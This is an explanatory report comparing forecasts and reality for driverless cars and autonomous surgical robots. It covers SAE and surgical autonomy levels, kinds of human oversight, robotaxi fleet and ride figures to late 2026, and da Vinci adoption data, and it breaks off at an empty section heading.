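# Why driverless cars and robotic surgery arrived more slowly than predicted, and what human oversight did for safety

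## What counts as driverless, as autonomous surgery, and as human oversight

A driverless car completes a trip with nobody driving it, either from inside the car or by remote control. In autonomous surgery, a machine itself carries out steps on a patient's tissue, with or without a surgeon watching. In the 2010s, carmakers and technology firms forecast driverless cars for about 2020, and many people expected surgical robots to operate by themselves one day. As of late 2026, driverless taxis run in a limited set of cities, and surgeons still control almost all surgical robots by hand.

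Everyday terms don't clearly separate the technologies that arrived from those that did not. People use "self-driving" both for a taxi with an empty front seat and for a car whose owner must watch the road throughout, and "robotic surgery" usually means an operation in which the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements. Engineers prefer levels of automation, which sort systems by how much the machine does and who must step in. The definitions run to dozens of pages, but a reader can understand most of them by asking who has to act when something goes wrong.

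### The levels for cars

The usual scale for car automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from a global association of engineers. The scale has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Each level describes the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 1 on a country road and Level 3 in a motorway jam.

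At Level 0 the driver does all the driving and deals with every problem. A car that brakes automatically in an emergency can still be Level 0, because a momentary intervention does not take over any lasting part of the driving. At Level 1 the software handles either the steering or the speed. A common example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If it lets the gap shrink in a bend, the driver has to notice and brake.

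Level 2 software is a supervised driving system. It both steers and controls speed, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and remains the driver. In an SAE International interview, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, placed Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise at this level. The software recognises some hazards and misses others, and it may give no warning when it misses one, so the person must be ready at any moment to notice that action is needed and to take it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives the good rule of thumb that anyone who has to pay attention is still driving.

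At Level 3 the software does all the driving while it is on, and the person may look away but must stay ready to resume control, which is called a takeover. SAE International gives the example of a system that drives in freeway jams and comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. The system alerts the person and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes the wheel. Experiments are needed to determine whether that is long enough. The person must also respond to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tyre, even without an alert. Wendling thought the car itself has to manage anything urgent first, since handing over in the middle of an emergency "doesn't make sense".

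Level 4 removes the person's duty. If the software or the car fails, the software must deal with the failure, and anyone in the driver's seat is a passenger who may be asleep. Level 4 software works only in the conditions its makers designed it for. A Level 5 car has no such limit and can go wherever, and in whatever weather, a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. It may still pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm, as a sensible driver would.

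### Operating domain and safe stop

A Level 4 system is designed to work alone within its operating domain, which is a set of places, roads, weather and speeds. SAE International's standard uses the term "operational design domain". One of its examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. All the conditions must hold at once, so a car designed for one city district in dry weather is outside its domain when heavy snow falls there. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but a company may also set them for business reasons, such as expected revenue or its appetite for risk. A small operating domain alone is therefore weak evidence that the software could not work outside it.

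A safe stop is a state, such as a car parked at the kerb, that a failing system can reach without human help. In a typical case, the main power supply fails and the software uses a backup supply to switch on the hazard lights, steer to the shoulder, park and call for assistance. SAE International uses a broader term, "minimal risk condition", which also covers stops made by a person. "Safe" is relative, since the best available option may be to stop in the lane of travel.

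The safe stop also marks the boundary between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 car may well be able to pull over by itself on a road with a clear shoulder, but it may not on a bridge without one. If the design relies on a person in even some of these cases, the system is still Level 3.

### Why the step from Level 2 to Level 4 is so large

A Level 2 car relies on its driver to catch the software's mistakes, while a Level 4 car has to manage without that help, though the two can look identical on an uneventful motorway drive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car's software makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 miles and that an attentive driver catches 99 errors out of 100. One error in a million miles then goes uncaught. Without the driver, the software would have to be a hundred times more reliable to match that rate. This calculation leaves out the mistakes that drivers make themselves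 and assumes that their attention never slips, but it shows how a system can seem nearly finished under supervision and still be a long way from working alone.

Level 4 software must recognise everything in its operating domain that matters for driving, whereas Level 2 software can leave some of this to a person. A Level 4 system must also detect its own failures and the edge of its domain, and it needs backup equipment, such as a second computing module, to reach a safe stop if the first one breaks.

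SAE International states that the levels imply no order of merit or sophistication. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades because little can get in their way, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. The scale also has no half levels. Wendling told SAE International that the industry's "Level 2-Plus" does not exist, because a car that drives itself except when it makes mistakes still needs someone to watch it.

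The maker also assigns the level, by declaring what it designed the system to do, and no outside test can determine it. A company developing a Level 4 system usually puts a safety driver in the car, an employee who must take over if the software errs. The system still counts as Level 4, although a person is catching its mistakes and the car is not driverless in any useful sense. SAE International's definition of "driverless operation" concerns only the people on board, so a car with an empty front seat and a person at a remote wheel, ready to take over, would meet it. That remote driver has to count as a driver in any judgment of what the machine can do alone.

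### The levels for surgery

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots, with the scale for cars as a precedent. The table applies the same question to these levels. Its device examples come from two reviews, *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues) for Levels 0 and 1, and *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) for Levels 2 and 3. The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, regulates medical devices in the United States. The table also draws on *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) for who must react at Levels 2 and 3.

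| Level | What the robot does | Who must act when something goes wrong | A real device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Reproduces the surgeon's hand movements, sometimes scaled down | The surgeon, whose hands are on the controls | da Vinci (Intuitive Surgical), widely used in abdominal surgery |
| 1, robot assistance | Guides or restricts the surgeon's movements | The surgeon, who has continuous control | Mako (Stryker), for joint replacement |
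| 2, task autonomy | Carries out one task that the surgeon has specified and started | The surgeon, who must notice the problem and solve it | AquaBeam (Procept BioRobotics), which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Produces a plan, then carries it out once the surgeon approves | In principle the robot, which must solve the problem or hand over to the surgeon | TSolution One (Think Surgical), which mills bone in knee and hip surgery |
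| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | The robot, with the supervising doctor behind it | None |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation | The robot | None |

Robot-assisted surgery, in which the robot reproduces a surgeon's hand movements and makes no decisions, is Level 0. Most of what hospitals advertise as robotic surgery is Level 0, and most cleared devices are at the bottom of the scale. Autonomous surgery begins at Level 2. Yang and colleagues distinguish Level 1 from Level 2 by whether the surgeon's control is continuous or discrete. In their example of discrete control, the surgeon marks where a line of stitches should go, then monitors the robot as it sews and intervenes if necessary.

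Reviewers disagree about where some devices belong. Lee and colleagues start their version of the scale at Level 1, so they place robots that only copy the surgeon's hand movements there. Attanasio and colleagues describe commercial surgical robots as still at Level 0, yet they use Mako, a commercial product, as an example of Level 1. A surgical robot's level is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whose scale it comes from.

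The same level number can mean different things in driving and surgery. In a car, Level 3 is the first level at which the person may stop watching. Yang and colleagues likewise wrote that a Level 3 surgical robot can perform a task without close oversight. Lee and colleagues put TSolution One at Level 3 because its software generates a plan for the individual patient, but the surgeon who uses it still supervises by watching the monitor and the cutting tool. Their classification is based on planning and doesn't specify who catches errors during the cut.

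Splitting the work into parts helps clear up the confusion. Nagy and Haidegger describe a technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, that divides a medical system's autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the execution. With TSolution One, the machine generates the options and executes the selected one, while the surgeon selects and monitors. Judged by who must act, it looks much more like a Level 2 car than a Level 3 car.

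Level 4 also means different things for cars and surgical robots. A Level 4 car has no human supervisor on board. Yang and colleagues compare a Level 4 surgical robot to a trainee surgeon who operates under a senior surgeon's supervision, and they note that the treating physician keeps significant control from Level 1 through Level 4. The surgical counterpart of the driverless car is therefore Level 5, which they described in 2017 as science fiction.

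### Four kinds of human oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can approve, watch, correct or stop a machine's action. These roles place very different demands on the person. Arguments about whether oversight works often go wrong because the two sides have different roles in mind.

In the most direct arrangement, a person controls every movement, as with an ordinary car or the da Vinci surgical robot. Someone who steers a car from an office with a joystick is still driving it, and SAE International does not count remote driving as automation.

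A person may instead watch the machine and take over when it errs, as a driver using Super Cruise does, or a surgeon watching TSolution One mill bone. Their hands are idle most of the time, and they contribute to safety only by noticing the rare error soon enough. Super Cruise therefore tracks the driver's face with a camera and switches off if the driver looks away too much. The user of a Level 3 system does not have to watch the road but must be ready to take over. In either case, the level specifies what the person is supposed to do. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver, and that a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the designated fallback. An arrangement can therefore officially include human oversight while nobody is overseeing the machine.

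In remote assistance, staff at a distance answer a driverless car's questions without steering it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops before an object that seems too large to drive over, and an assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car it can proceed. Wendling distinguished assistance from driving using the example of a car that can pass a double-parked vehicle only by crossing into the oncoming lane. The system is at Level 3 if a remote worker steers the car past with a joystick, and at Level 4 if the worker sends instructions and the software carries out the manoeuvre. At Level 4, the software still has to avoid oncoming traffic by itself and must be able to stop safely if no answer comes.

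None of the Level 2 and Level 3 surgical devices that Lee and colleagues describe works like this. The operator of CorPath GRX, a robot for procedures on blood vessels, does work from a remote workspace, but moves the instruments with a joystick.

In the last arrangement, a person approves a plan before the machine carries it out. This is common in surgery but has no close equivalent in driving. In prostate biopsies, the Mona Lisa robot proposes where to take samples, and the urologist can change the proposal before the robot positions the needle guide. A car passenger chooses a destination, but SAE International does not count that choice as part of the driving task, and nobody could approve in advance how a car will respond to traffic that has not yet appeared. The nearest equivalent is a remote assistant drawing a new path for the car around a building site.

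Approval can stop a bad plan but can't prevent errors in carrying out a good one, so TSolution One also has a surgeon watch the cut. Approval also settles who is responsible for the result, since the device makers and the regulator treat the surgeon as the decision-maker. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough for robots with more autonomy than those on sale.

These distinctions don't explain why driverless cars and autonomous surgery reached the public much later, and in a much narrower form, than forecasters expected. They also leave open whether the people in these roles improved safety by catching the machines' errors, or mainly carried the responsibility for errors they were badly placed to catch.

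## Driverless cars: what was forecast and what is on the road in 2026

Most of the well-known forecasts for driverless cars were made between 2012 and 2019, and most of the predicted dates fell between 2017 and 2021. The forecasters usually ran the project or the company that paid for it, but they promised different things. Ford's chief executive promised a taxi service, Tesla's promised a car that could drive itself anywhere, and Lyft's president promised a change in how most of his customers travelled. A taxi service can open with a few dozen cars in one suburb, but keeping the other two promises requires cars that work almost everywhere.

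### What people forecast

Google began building driverless cars in 2009, and two early forecasts came from Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, and Chris Urmson, the engineer leading the project. Others came from Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, Mark Fields, then chief executive of Ford, and John Zimmer, then president of Lyft, a ride-hailing company he had co-founded. General Motors (GM) made forecasts for Cruise, a San Francisco firm it had bought in 2016. Baidu is the Chinese search company that develops the Apollo driving software. The sceptics include Steven Shladover, a long-standing researcher on automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute.

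| Who, and where | Date | Forecast | For when | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, at the signing of California's driverless-car law | September 2012 | "Ordinary people" would experience the technology within a number of years one could count on one hand | 2017 | Selected Phoenix residents rode with safety drivers in 2017; driverless rides opened to the public in October 2020 |
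| Urmson, TED talk | March 2015 | His team was committed to his 11-year-old son never needing a driving licence, for which the boy would be old enough in four and a half years | Late 2019 | No driverless taxi service was open to the general public by then |
| Musk, interview with *Fortune* | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" in about two years | End of 2017 | The software Tesla sells for its ordinary cars is still a supervised driving system |
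| Urmson, South by Southwest festival | March 2016 | Somewhere between three and thirty years, depending on the place | 2019 to 2046 | The first public service opened after four and a half years; most places have none |
| Shladover, article in *Scientific American* | June 2016 | No car able to drive in every situation until about 2075 | 2075 | No such car exists |
| Fields, press event | August 2016 | A high-volume Level 4 car with no steering wheel or pedals, working in a ride-hailing service | 2021 | Ford never launched one |
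| Zimmer, online essay | September 2016 | Driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025 | 2021 and 2025 | Neither happened |
| Pratt, CES trade show | January 2017 | The industry was "not even close" to Level 5 | No date | No car has reached Level 5 |
| Baidu, launch of Apollo | April 2017 | Fully autonomous driving on highways and open city roads, introduced gradually | 2020 | Paid rides with no driver or safety driver began in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022 |
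| GM, briefing for investors | November 2017 | A commercial launch at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise sold driverless rides in part of San Francisco from June 2022; GM ended its funding in December 2024 |
| Musk, Tesla investor day | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | 2020 | First rides in June 2025, with an employee in the car; about 1,300 vehicles in December 2026 |

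Brin's forecast is the hardest to judge because it depends on what counts as experiencing the technology. He was right to the year if a ride with a safety driver counts, but three years off if the front seat must be empty. Musk's forecasts are easier to judge because he kept renewing them. In July 2020 he told a conference in Shanghai that the basic functions of Level 5 would be complete that year. In January 2021 and again in January 2022, he told investors that he expected Tesla's software to drive more safely than a person by the end of the year.

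Urmson's two statements are only a year apart, and he was leading Google's project when he made both. In the later one he said the technology would probably come first to places with good weather and easy roads, which turned out to be an accurate description of suburban Phoenix. The table is not a fair sample of what engineers in the field believed, because it lists the statements people remember, and people tend to remember bold ones. A much more cautious view was in print by mid-2016, before Ford, Lyft, Baidu and GM made their promises.

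### From test cars to paid rides

Google tested its cars with safety drivers for the first years. In a demonstration in October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected families around Phoenix, with safety drivers, and that autumn it began running some cars in the suburb of Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo launched a paid service in December 2018, again with safety drivers. In October 2020, eight years after Brin's remark, it opened driverless rides to anyone with its app in part of the Phoenix suburbs.

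Two of its best-funded rivals did not last. Argo AI, backed by Ford and Volkswagen, closed in October 2022. It had run cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin that year but had not opened a driverless service to the public. GM's Cruise charged for driverless night-time rides in San Francisco. After one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended its permits, and fourteen months later GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. GM had promised a launch at scale for 2019, but its paid driverless service ran for about sixteen months.

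Waymo meanwhile moved into larger cities. It began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County*. Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) reports that Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024. Levin, in *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*, put the figure at 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026, by which time Waymo had expanded from three markets to ten. Weekly rides thus grew fivefold in the first eleven months and doubled in the next eleven.

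### Waymo at the end of 2026

By the autumn Waymo had added five more cities. It now carries passengers in 15 areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego, Phoenix, Las Vegas, Denver, Dallas, Houston, Austin, San Antonio, Atlanta, Nashville, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. The Los Angeles Times also gives 15, though Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas in mid-November. These rides have no employee in the car, and Waymo had logged more than 270 million miles this way by the end of June 2026 (Waymo, 2026).

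Waymo's fleet is about 4,000 cars. Stumpf gave that figure in October in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, citing a report by the news site Semafor, which relied on people familiar with the company's plans. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, so the estimate is probably close. Waymo reportedly plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

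Waymo's co-chief executive also set a public goal of a million rides a week by the end of 2026. With the deadline close, Waymo looks very likely to miss the goal. In November, InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending* put the total at "over 500,000" a week, and Infobae used much the same figure on 3 December. The true number may be well above 500,000. But half a million rides a week across 4,000 cars is about 18 rides per car per day, and at that rate a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars. Waymo reportedly wanted a fleet of that size by the end of 2026 but did not have it in October.

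Figures that Waymo must file with California's regulator are better evidence, and they point the same way. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the filing for July to September. Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. That was 50% more than in September 2025 but only about 8% above the peak of the previous April. To reach one million rides a week nationally, Waymo would have needed more than 640,000 from the twelve cities outside California. California's share must be large, since 357,000 is more than half of any national total below about 714,000.

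Hubbard also found that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles that quarter without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. He suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that cars may have been driving in areas Waymo had not yet opened, but he could not confirm either. The same filing lists 161,824 times that Waymo's remote assistance staff helped a car, about four for every hundred rides.

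Waymo began carrying riders on California freeways in November 2025, stopped in May 2026 and started again in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and had not resumed them by early December. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, named five areas that lost them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. During the earlier pause, by Hubbard's calculation, weekly rides in California fell from about 315,000 in June to 288,000 in July and August, so the new suspension makes a late surge towards a million even less likely.

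### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla opened a small service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety employee in each car. It is unclear exactly when the employees left. UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*, citing the technology site TechCrunch, dates their removal in Austin to January 2026. But in March Levin found that only a limited number of the cars were running without one. On 20 August Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, wrote only that the Austin fleet now looked fully autonomous. The removal seems to have taken most of the period from January to August. Tesla has since expanded to Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami and Orlando. Its Dallas cars have run around the clock with nobody in the driver's seat since 11 November, but Tesla did not tell TechCrunch whether the San Antonio cars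 would carry safety staff. In the San Francisco Bay Area people drive the cars because Tesla lacks the permits to carry passengers without a driver in California.

The size of Tesla's robotaxi operation depends on the measure used. *Tesla's Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026), published by Teslarati, a site devoted to the company, reports that Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,507 Tesla vehicles in November and 1,321 of Waymo's. Teslarati points out that registered cars are not necessarily carrying riders, and UA.News counted five cars in Miami. Miles driven are a better measure. Tesla announced on 3 September that its cars had driven more than a million miles without a monitor on board, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Three months later it claimed ten million autonomous miles. In *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million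 Autonomous Miles*, Kothari could not establish whether the new figure includes miles with a safety employee in the car, and a tenfold rise in one quarter would be surprising if it does not.

Amazon-owned Zoox uses a purpose-built pod with no driver's seat, so no safety driver rides in it. In March 2026 Levin described Zoox's services in Las Vegas and San Francisco as pilots that the company was about to expand, with testing to follow in Austin and Miami.

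China has several operators of roughly Tesla's scale or larger. Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Baidu (2026) put its reach at 30 cities in October. That count includes cities at very different stages: fully driverless commercial rides in Shenzhen and Dubai, driverless tests without a commercial service in Hong Kong, and road tests in London. Its cars covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres (21 million miles) between July and September, though "autonomous" does not necessarily mean that nobody was at the wheel. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone over the same months.

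Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and was aiming for 3,500 by the end of the year. Its unaudited results, Pony AI's *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), describe all three of its current models as in fully driverless commercial service. WeRide had over 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, in more than 60 cities in 13 countries, according to Huxiu's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). Some of WeRide's services are driverless, as in Abu Dhabi, where it began selling rides with nobody at the wheel in late 2025. Others still have a safety driver on board, so the fleet total does not show how many of its vehicles operate without one.

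### How far off the forecasts were

Most of the forecasts were not far off if judged by when a first service opened. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix three years after Brin's date and about one year after Urmson's. Baidu was two years late, and GM was three years late if a few dozen cars in part of San Francisco count as a launch at scale. Tesla first carried passengers with no employee on board more than five years after Musk's date of 2020. Ford never launched the service that Fields promised.

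Driverless cars account for a very small share of all travel in the United States. Americans made about 370 billion trips in 2017, or roughly seven billion a week, according to the Federal Highway Administration's household survey. Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal about one in 14,000 of those trips. The survey counts each person's trip separately, so the share would be about one in 7,000 if every Waymo carried two passengers. Even with other plausible corrections and a generous allowance for Tesla and Zoox, the share stays far below 1%.

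Geographic reach falls somewhere between the two. Driverless rides are available in fifteen American metropolitan areas, including the country's second-largest city, up from a single suburb in 2020. But Denver is Waymo's northernmost city, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026), and Tesla offers driverless rides only in Texas and Florida. New York and Chicago were still on Waymo's list of future cities in March. Service covers only part of each city. It covers 24 square miles in Las Vegas. In Los Angeles it covered 210 before the October expansion, and it still excludes the main airport. Waymo hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028. In Europe, Pony.ai began driverless test rides for invited passengers in Zagreb in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is PONY Stock Rising In Pre-Market*.

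Brin's, Baidu's and GM's forecasts of a first service in a chosen place came true a few years late, though GM's did so only briefly. The forecasts about scale are still far from being met. Waymo, Tesla, Pony.ai and WeRide together have about 10,000 vehicles, some of which still carry a safety driver. That is 1% of the million that Musk expected from Tesla alone in 2020, and adding Apollo Go's fleet would still leave the total far below a million.

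Zimmer's forecast was no more accurate. Lyft offers Waymo's cars in Nashville, and its larger competitor Uber is aiming for 2,000 robotaxis worldwide by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. On the predicted end of private car ownership, Waymo's public affairs manager, Claire Sands, told an audience in San Antonio in November that asking residents to give up their cars was unreasonable and that "it's not going to happen".

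Private buyers are closer to being able to own a driverless car. Tesla has invited selected customers to buy its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription. Teslarati reported that Tesla was aiming to deliver the first ones in December 2026, in the five Texas cities where its taxis already run. Even if those deliveries happen on time, the Cybercab will be a Level 4 car for a handful of cities. The "complete autonomy" Musk forecast in 2015 meant a car that could go anywhere, and nobody has built one. Shladover's date for such a car is 2075, so it's too early to say whether his forecast was too cautious.

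## Robotic surgery: surgeon-controlled robots spread, autonomous ones did not

Surgeons performed about 3,153,000 operations with da Vinci robots in 2025, according to preliminary figures from the manufacturer, Intuitive (2026). A surgeon at a console controlled the instruments in all of them. A few models of robot that cut or remove tissue by themselves are also on sale, but each does one narrow job. Only these autonomous robots could be called late, and even that depends on what people had predicted.

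### The spread of robot-assisted surgery

The FDA cleared its first surgical robot, AESOP, in 1993 (Lee and colleagues). AESOP held and moved the camera during keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments. In July 2000 the FDA cleared da Vinci, which lets the surgeon control several instrument arms as well as the camera, for general keyhole surgery. *Global strategies for the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Tustumi, Bolm and colleagues, 2025) reports a total of eight da Vinci systems in the United States and Europe in 1999 and 79 in 2001. By the end of September 2026 there were 12,094 worldwide, 12% more than a year earlier (Intuitive, 2026).

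The number of da Vinci operations is growing faster than the number of robots. Operations rose 18% in 2025, from 2,683,000 the year before, and in October Intuitive expected growth of 14% to 15% for 2026, which would bring the year's total to about 3.6 million. Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026) counts more than 20 million patients by the end of 2025, so well over a quarter of all da Vinci operations took place in 2024 and 2025. These are the company's own counts, but they are consistent with its chief executive's other figure of over 10,000 procedures a day in the third quarter of 2026, which also includes procedures with Ion, a separate robot for taking lung biopsies.

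At 73 hospitals that perform more than 90% of the surgery in Michigan, the robotic share of general surgery (hernias, gallbladders, bowels and similar work) rose from 1.8% in 2012 to 15.1% in 2018. *Trends in the Adoption of Robotic Surgery for Common Surgical Procedures* (Sheetz, Claflin and Dimick, 2020) reports these figures from registry data on 169,404 patients. Trained staff recorded the method from the surgeons' own reports, which is more reliable than working from billing codes. The shares include operations in which the surgeon started with the robot but had to abandon it partway through.

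Robotic surgery also spread outside Michigan. According to *Trends in Use of Robotic Surgery for Privately Insured Patients*, the robotic share of four common operations among patients on Medicare, the American public insurance program for older people, rose from 0.5% in 2010 to 11.9% in 2018. The table also includes some later figures for Japan, from *Disproportionate expansion of radical prostatectomy among older men in Japan*; for weight-loss surgery, from *Procedure-specific outcomes of robotic versus laparoscopic Roux-en-Y gastric bypass and biliopancreatic diversion*; and for a single health system, from *Surgeon practice variation drives disposable supply cost in inguinal hernia repair*.

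| Operation | Where | Robotic share at the start | Robotic share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate removal for cancer | Japan | 61.0% (2016) | 94.5% (2024) |
| Groin hernia repair | One health system, 137 surgeons | 8.7% (2017) | 66.0% (2024) |
| Gastric bypass | A registry of weight-loss surgery | 8.6% (2015) | 44.0% (2024) |
| Groin hernia repair | Michigan | 0.7% (2012) | 28.8% (2018) |
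| Removal of part or all of the colon | Michigan | 2.5% (2012) | 16.3% (2018) |
| Gallbladder removal | Michigan | 2.5% (2012) | 7.5% (2018) |
| Complex cancer operations | Michigan | 2.1% (2012) | 3.9% (2018) |

Surgical robots spread first in prostate surgery. *Outcomes of prostate cancer patients after robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* cites earlier research that put their share of American prostate removals at up to 90% by 2014. In South Korea, the robotic operation arrived in 2005 and had overtaken the conventional one by 2013. *Trends in the diffusion of robotic surgery* (Marcus, Hughes‐Hallett and colleagues, 2017) used English hospital records from 2006 to 2014 and found that robotic surgery spread rapidly in prostate removal, moderately in partial kidney removal, and slowly in hysterectomy.

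### Was that slow?

Surgeon-controlled robots spread quickly in prostate surgery, going from clearance to use in about nine operations in ten within 14 years. General surgery took longer to start. Twelve years after da Vinci's clearance, Michigan's surgeons still used a robot in fewer than one operation in fifty. The share of surgeons who did any robotic general surgery then rose from 8.7% to 35.1% in six years. In the 23 Michigan hospitals that began robotic surgery during the study, robots' share of operations reached 13.1% by the fourth year.

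Sheetz and colleagues were worried that robots were spreading too fast. Randomised trials had found no benefit over other methods for rectal cancer and possibly worse results for cervical cancer, and the FDA had warned against robotic surgery for breast and cervical cancers. Observational studies of hernia repair, gallbladder removal and several other operations had found no better outcomes. In hospitals that bought a robot, the share of operations done by ordinary keyhole surgery had been growing by 1.3 percentage points a year, and afterwards it shrank slightly. Surgeons were therefore replacing some keyhole surgery, which was cheaper and already worked well, with robotic surgery. Tustumi and colleagues reply that trials miss some of the robot's advantages, such as less strain on the surgeon, and that a new model is often on sale before a trial of the old one has finished. Those are fair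 criticisms of trials, but evidence of benefit to patients is still missing.

The spread has also been very uneven. Of the 9,902 da Vinci systems in place at the end of 2024, 5,807 were in the United States, 1,867 in Europe, 1,745 in Asia and 483 in all other countries. Surgeons worldwide perform more than 300 million operations a year by the most widely used estimate, and da Vinci systems are used in about 1% of them. Many of the rest, such as cataract operations, are not suited to this robot. Even so, 1% of the world's surgery is a far larger share than Waymo's one in 14,000 American trips.

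Robot-assisted surgery, in which a surgeon controls the robot, is a poor example of a technology that arrived late, because hospitals in rich countries adopted it widely, and almost completely for some operations.

### The few robots that work on tissue by themselves

Lee and colleagues counted autonomous robots on the American market. They collected all FDA decisions since January 2015 from the databases for the two clearance routes that surgical robots use, and searched a third database of device identifiers for robots. Removing duplicates left 37,981 records. They read 6,445 reports in full and identified 49 separate robots from them.

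One researcher did all the screening and repeated it on separate days. The team relied on regulatory summaries and company websites and did not test the devices. It excluded machines that treat patients without an incision, such as radiotherapy robots, and counted successive models from one company as a single robot.

Of the 49 robots, 42 were at Level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four were at Level 2 and three at Level 3.

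Even this small number overstates how much the machines do alone. Three of the four Level 2 robots automate only a small part of the work. Senhance, for abdominal surgery, moves the camera by tracking the surgeon's eyes. CorPath GRX makes some preset movements to help steer instruments through blood vessels. TMINI, a hand-held tool for knee surgery, corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand. The fourth, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue along a path the surgeon has set in advance. Of the Level 3 robots, Mona Lisa only positions a needle guide, while TSolution One cuts bone and ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles from the scalp for transplants. So only three of the 49 robots clearly carry out steps on tissue themselves, and none of those three sews tissue together or separates one organ from another.

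Lee and colleagues saw a trend towards greater autonomy, but their data support it only weakly. Two of the three Level 3 robots were first cleared in 2011 and the third in 2015, with no new ones in the next eight years. Three of the 15 robots in the review that the FDA first cleared before 2015 (20%) were at Level 2 or 3, compared with four of the 34 first cleared later (12%). The numbers are too small to show a decline, and the older group contains only robots whose makers went back to the FDA after 2015, but there is no sign of a rise. Most of the growth was in new robots that surgeons control directly.

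Reviewers also disagree about AquaBeam's level. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, repeat the tally of four Level 2 devices and three Level 3 devices, but describe AquaBeam as Level 3 because it follows a plan made for the individual patient without direct control by the surgeon. Lee and colleagues presumably chose Level 2 because the surgeon has to draw up that plan. Moving AquaBeam would make the tally three at Level 2 and four at Level 3, but the more important count, of devices above Level 3, would still be zero.

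The tally stops in December 2023. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) still listed the same three Level 3 robots in August 2026. It took the list from Lee and colleagues, however, so it is not independent evidence that the FDA has cleared nothing more autonomous since. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, 2026) found in September that surgeons still controlled the operation in hospitals. That month, the latest da Vinci gained European clearance for instruments that let surgeons feel how hard they push and pull. This improves the robot, but surgeons still make every decision.

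### How close the research is to patients

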